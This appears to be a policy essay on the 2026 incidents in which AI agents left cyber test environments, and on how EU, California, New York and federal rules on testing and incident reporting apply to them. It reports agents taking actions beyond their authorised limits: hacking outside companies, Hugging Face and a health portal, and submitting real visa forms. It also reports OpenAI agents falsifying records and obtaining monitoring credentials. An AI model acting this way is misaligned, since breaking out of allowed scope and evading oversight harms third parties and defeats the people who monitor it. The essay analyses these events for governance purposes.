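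These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike CAISI and AISI, the Commission can therefore insist on testing a model.

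The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in the details of Article 55. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four risks, one of which is offensive cyber capability. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators as well as testing internally. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. The second exception could matter because few organisations do this work.

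The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. For serious cybersecurity breaches, the first report is due within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved.

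Signing the code is optional, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so. Its only deadline for reporting an incident is the vague one in Article 55.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft, respond to incidents and manage risks from models they use only internally.

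The law lets each company decide which tests to run and how much of the testing outsiders do. It affects testing mainly by penalizing companies that break their own frameworks. For example, a company that promises in its framework to isolate cyber tests, then runs one with an open connection, may have broken the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to promise little.

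*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, compares state rules for reporting AI incidents. California allows 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, allow 72 hours instead of 15 days but define an incident in essentially the same way.

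That definition is narrow. In California, an incident counts in four cases:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk becomes real, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
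- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can apply when nobody has been hurt and nothing catastrophic has happened. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke deception.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the law's threshold. OpenAI's agents in July may have come closest, since some tried to falsify records and others obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. But their deception was aimed mostly at a grading program, and a prosecutor would also have to show that it revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either side. A threshold this unclear is a poor basis for a 72-hour deadline, because a company may need longer to decide whether the law applies.

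Neither state law nor the EU code specifies whether a cyber test may have internet access or who must check the connection. They regulate a developer's assessment of its models in much more detail than the safety of that assessment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

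*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The accord also asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Unlike the EU code and the state laws, it directly addresses the behaviour seen in the summer's tests. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

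The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the ones the companies agreed in December:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

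Oddly, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards to be audited against. Each company also writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets a low one. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will also strain the few organisations able to do the work.

### Federal guidance on incidents

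In May 2026, six national cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on agents. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published practices for incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Compliance with both is voluntary.

The October document is more useful for testers because it defines what counts as an incident. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker was steering the agent. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of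 one.

This threshold is much lower than California's, and the difference could have mattered in OpenAI's July incident. The agents' takeover of the shared package service had hurt nobody outside, so the state definition would almost certainly not have applied. The takeover does appear to meet the federal definition of a control incident, and staff knew of it six days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the federal guidance, companies should also analyse the root cause and strengthen their controls before they resume, but OpenAI had not found the root cause when it restarted its tests.

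The definition fits the cases at Irregular less well. The agents there had no set scope and an open connection, so it is harder to say which limit they compromised. If the tester sets few enough limits, an agent can apparently break into a stranger's database without causing a clear control incident. A better definition would also cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the operator had set up.

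### One break-in and its deadlines

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a large Californian developer discovers that an agent has left a closed test. The agent's task was to break into a practice file server, but it got onto the internet and copied client records from an accounting firm in Lyon. Nobody is hurt, and the firm spends $200,000 cleaning up. The developer sells its models in Europe and New York and has signed the EU code.

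| Rule | Who would receive a report | Deadline | Is a report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US task force's instruction | Federal officials | Immediately | No law clearly requires one |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 4 March | Probably not |
| EU code | AI Office | 6 March | Probably |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 16 March | Probably not |
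| EU AI Act | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | Disputed |

The European answer depends on two disputes, one of which is about harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this arguably would not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches can count, but its guidance isn't binding. In the Lyon case, the copied client records would help the Commission, because data protection is a fundamental right in EU law.

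The other dispute is about the Act's exemption for research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the agent to enter a real company's computers. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable, while later incidents may not be.

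The exemption makes sense for the risks lawmakers had in mind, since a criminal cannot get harmful advice from a model that nobody can use. It makes much less sense for agents, which can harm outsiders before they are released. If the lawyers are right, a developer could have to send European authorities a report about a model it has sold, but not about a less tested one that escaped from its laboratory.

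None of the rules in the table requires anyone to send the report to the accounting firm, which needs it most. If the developer doesn't tell the firm, the firm may never learn of the break-in, and its clients won't know to protect themselves. Once the firm does learn of the breach, EU data protection law requires it to tell the French regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

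The fixed deadlines also start only when the developer discovers or assesses the incident, so Anthropic could have reported an April break-in in July and still met a five-day rule. A law could close this gap by also requiring developers to monitor high-risk tests while they are running.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

If an employee of the developer had broken into the accounting firm's computers, prosecutors would know which laws to apply. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to anyone who makes a computer perform a function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorised.

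Authorisation is the easier part to judge. A company cannot agree to a test it has never heard of, so most of the break-ins in 2026 clearly lacked permission.

When an AI agent makes an unauthorized attack during a test, it is hard to hold anyone criminally liable because the offence requires intent. The agent is not a person in law, so a court cannot convict it, even if it wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". The people who launched the test intended to attack only a practice network, which they had every right to do. A company can be guilty through its employees, but only if at least one of them had the necessary intent.

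When an AI agent acts by itself, the organisation that ran it is usually easy to identify once it has admitted running it. The difficulty is proving that anyone there had a guilty mind. Fischer and Presta therefore go a little too far when they write that no clear responsible party can be identified in such cases.

Carelessness is not enough for criminal liability either. The US and Britain both have offences that cover reckless damage, but the US offence requires intentional unauthorised access, and the British one requires the person to know that the act was unauthorised. A tester who forgot to close a connection meets neither condition. That would change if staff learned that an agent was inside a stranger's system and let it continue, because they would then know the access was unauthorised.

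Large numbers of runs raise a question that these laws never anticipated. English criminal courts allow a jury to find that someone intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person realised this. Suppose a developer knows that 1 run in 10,000 ends in a break-in. A single run almost certainly won't. Over 100,000 runs, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99995

so the developer can be virtually certain that some agent will break into something, though not which agent or whose computer. A prosecutor could try to build a case on this, but it would be a long way from any ordinary hacking trial.

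In the United States, prosecutors also have a policy of declining to prosecute good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. A developer would have some trouble relying on this policy after an escape, because the accounting firm's computers were never part of the research. But a developer that had checked its network and watched its agents could at least show that it had tried to avoid harm.

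Victims may do better in the civil courts. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, only a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care and a resulting loss. The accounting firm could cite its $200,000 bill as the loss and ask why nobody tested the connection. The claim might still fail, since courts often limit compensation for purely financial losses.

### How governments have responded to the 2026 incidents

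The EU has gone furthest. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has confirmed that requests went to providers of the most advanced models, without naming them. Constantin reports that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of model use. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

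A company can be fined for ignoring such a request or giving a misleading answer, even while the exemption is in dispute. The requests may also prove more useful than a penalty, because outsiders have mostly had to rely on what developers chose to publish. The reviewers who went into OpenAI had agreed not to assess its safeguards, whereas the AI Office has not agreed to any such limit.

The US has responded with instructions and warnings. The first case it responded to did not involve hacking. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

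The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by telling companies to report and fix any such behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system for companies to alert the government to breaches and other incidents.

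Companies that want government contracts and goodwill may well follow a direct instruction from the White House, but it is less clear what would happen to one that ignored it. Fischer and Presta find that no federal law clearly requires companies to report break-outs, and without such a law, companies have reported them unevenly. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

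Australia had reason to react more strongly, because an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal and the company first reported the breach to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In November, Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI. Prosecutors would face the same obstacle as in the US and Britain, because Australia's criminal code also requires that a person intend the access and know it is unauthorised.

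Britain is in an awkward position because AISI, which lost control of the agents in the country's most prominent case, is part of the government. AISI has tightened its procedures and asked METR to review the incident. That is a reasonable start, but a company would do the same. If the government wants to hold companies to a higher standard, it will also need someone outside AISI to supervise AISI.

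By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have fined or charged anyone over these incidents.

### Should test standards be binding?

The Trump administration most clearly favours voluntary standards. When signing the accord, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them. But the accord also says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

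A practical argument for this approach is that it is faster. Three federal agencies published their October practices a week after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms, while the EU is still arguing over whether a 2024 law covers testing. Tests also go out of date quickly, so a law that named a particular test would soon require developers to run one that every model passes.

A stronger argument is that penalties could make incident reports less candid. Hoefer points out that a good report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details help people prevent the next incident, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. A company facing penalties might have its lawyers write the report, and outsiders would then learn less. OpenAI's technical report on its July incident might have been much shorter if a regulator could have fined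 the company for what it disclosed.

Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the incidents have prompted calls for the government to step in. Senator Blunt Rochester has pressed Meta on which standards its tests followed. The EU already requires evaluation and reporting by law. OpenAI has cited its own incidents as proof that the industry needs stronger standards. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near-misses and encourage companies to report early and candidly.

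The basic argument for binding rules is that the people at risk have no say in a voluntary arrangement. Hugging Face did not sign the accord, and neither did the maintainer whose project AISI's agent attacked. A developer that skips a check saves its own time and puts other people's systems at risk. Voluntary promises also cover only the companies that make them, and those companies can weaken them later, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

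Protecting those who report their own mistakes is a known way to encourage candour. In the United States, a pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though crimes and accidents are excluded. AI law could similarly protect companies that report incidents promptly and penalise those that hide them. California has taken a small step in this direction by exempting incident reports from its public records law, but the state can still use them.

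To have helped at Irregular, a law would have had to require someone to try the internet connection and record the result. A ban on internet access in cyber tests would have done nothing there, because both companies already believed the connection was closed. Checking the connection would take little effort, and unlike a required benchmark, this requirement would not go out of date as models improve.

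This suggests making a few duties binding: checking that a dangerous test is isolated, monitoring it, and promptly telling both the victim and the government when an agent gets out. The choice of tasks, tools and scoring can stay voluntary, since mistakes there mostly produce bad measurements and rarely harm outsiders. The US will have to decide soon how much to require. The task force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days after its first meeting, to settle how the government should handle the technology. That deadline falls twelve days after the companies' own minimum standards are due.
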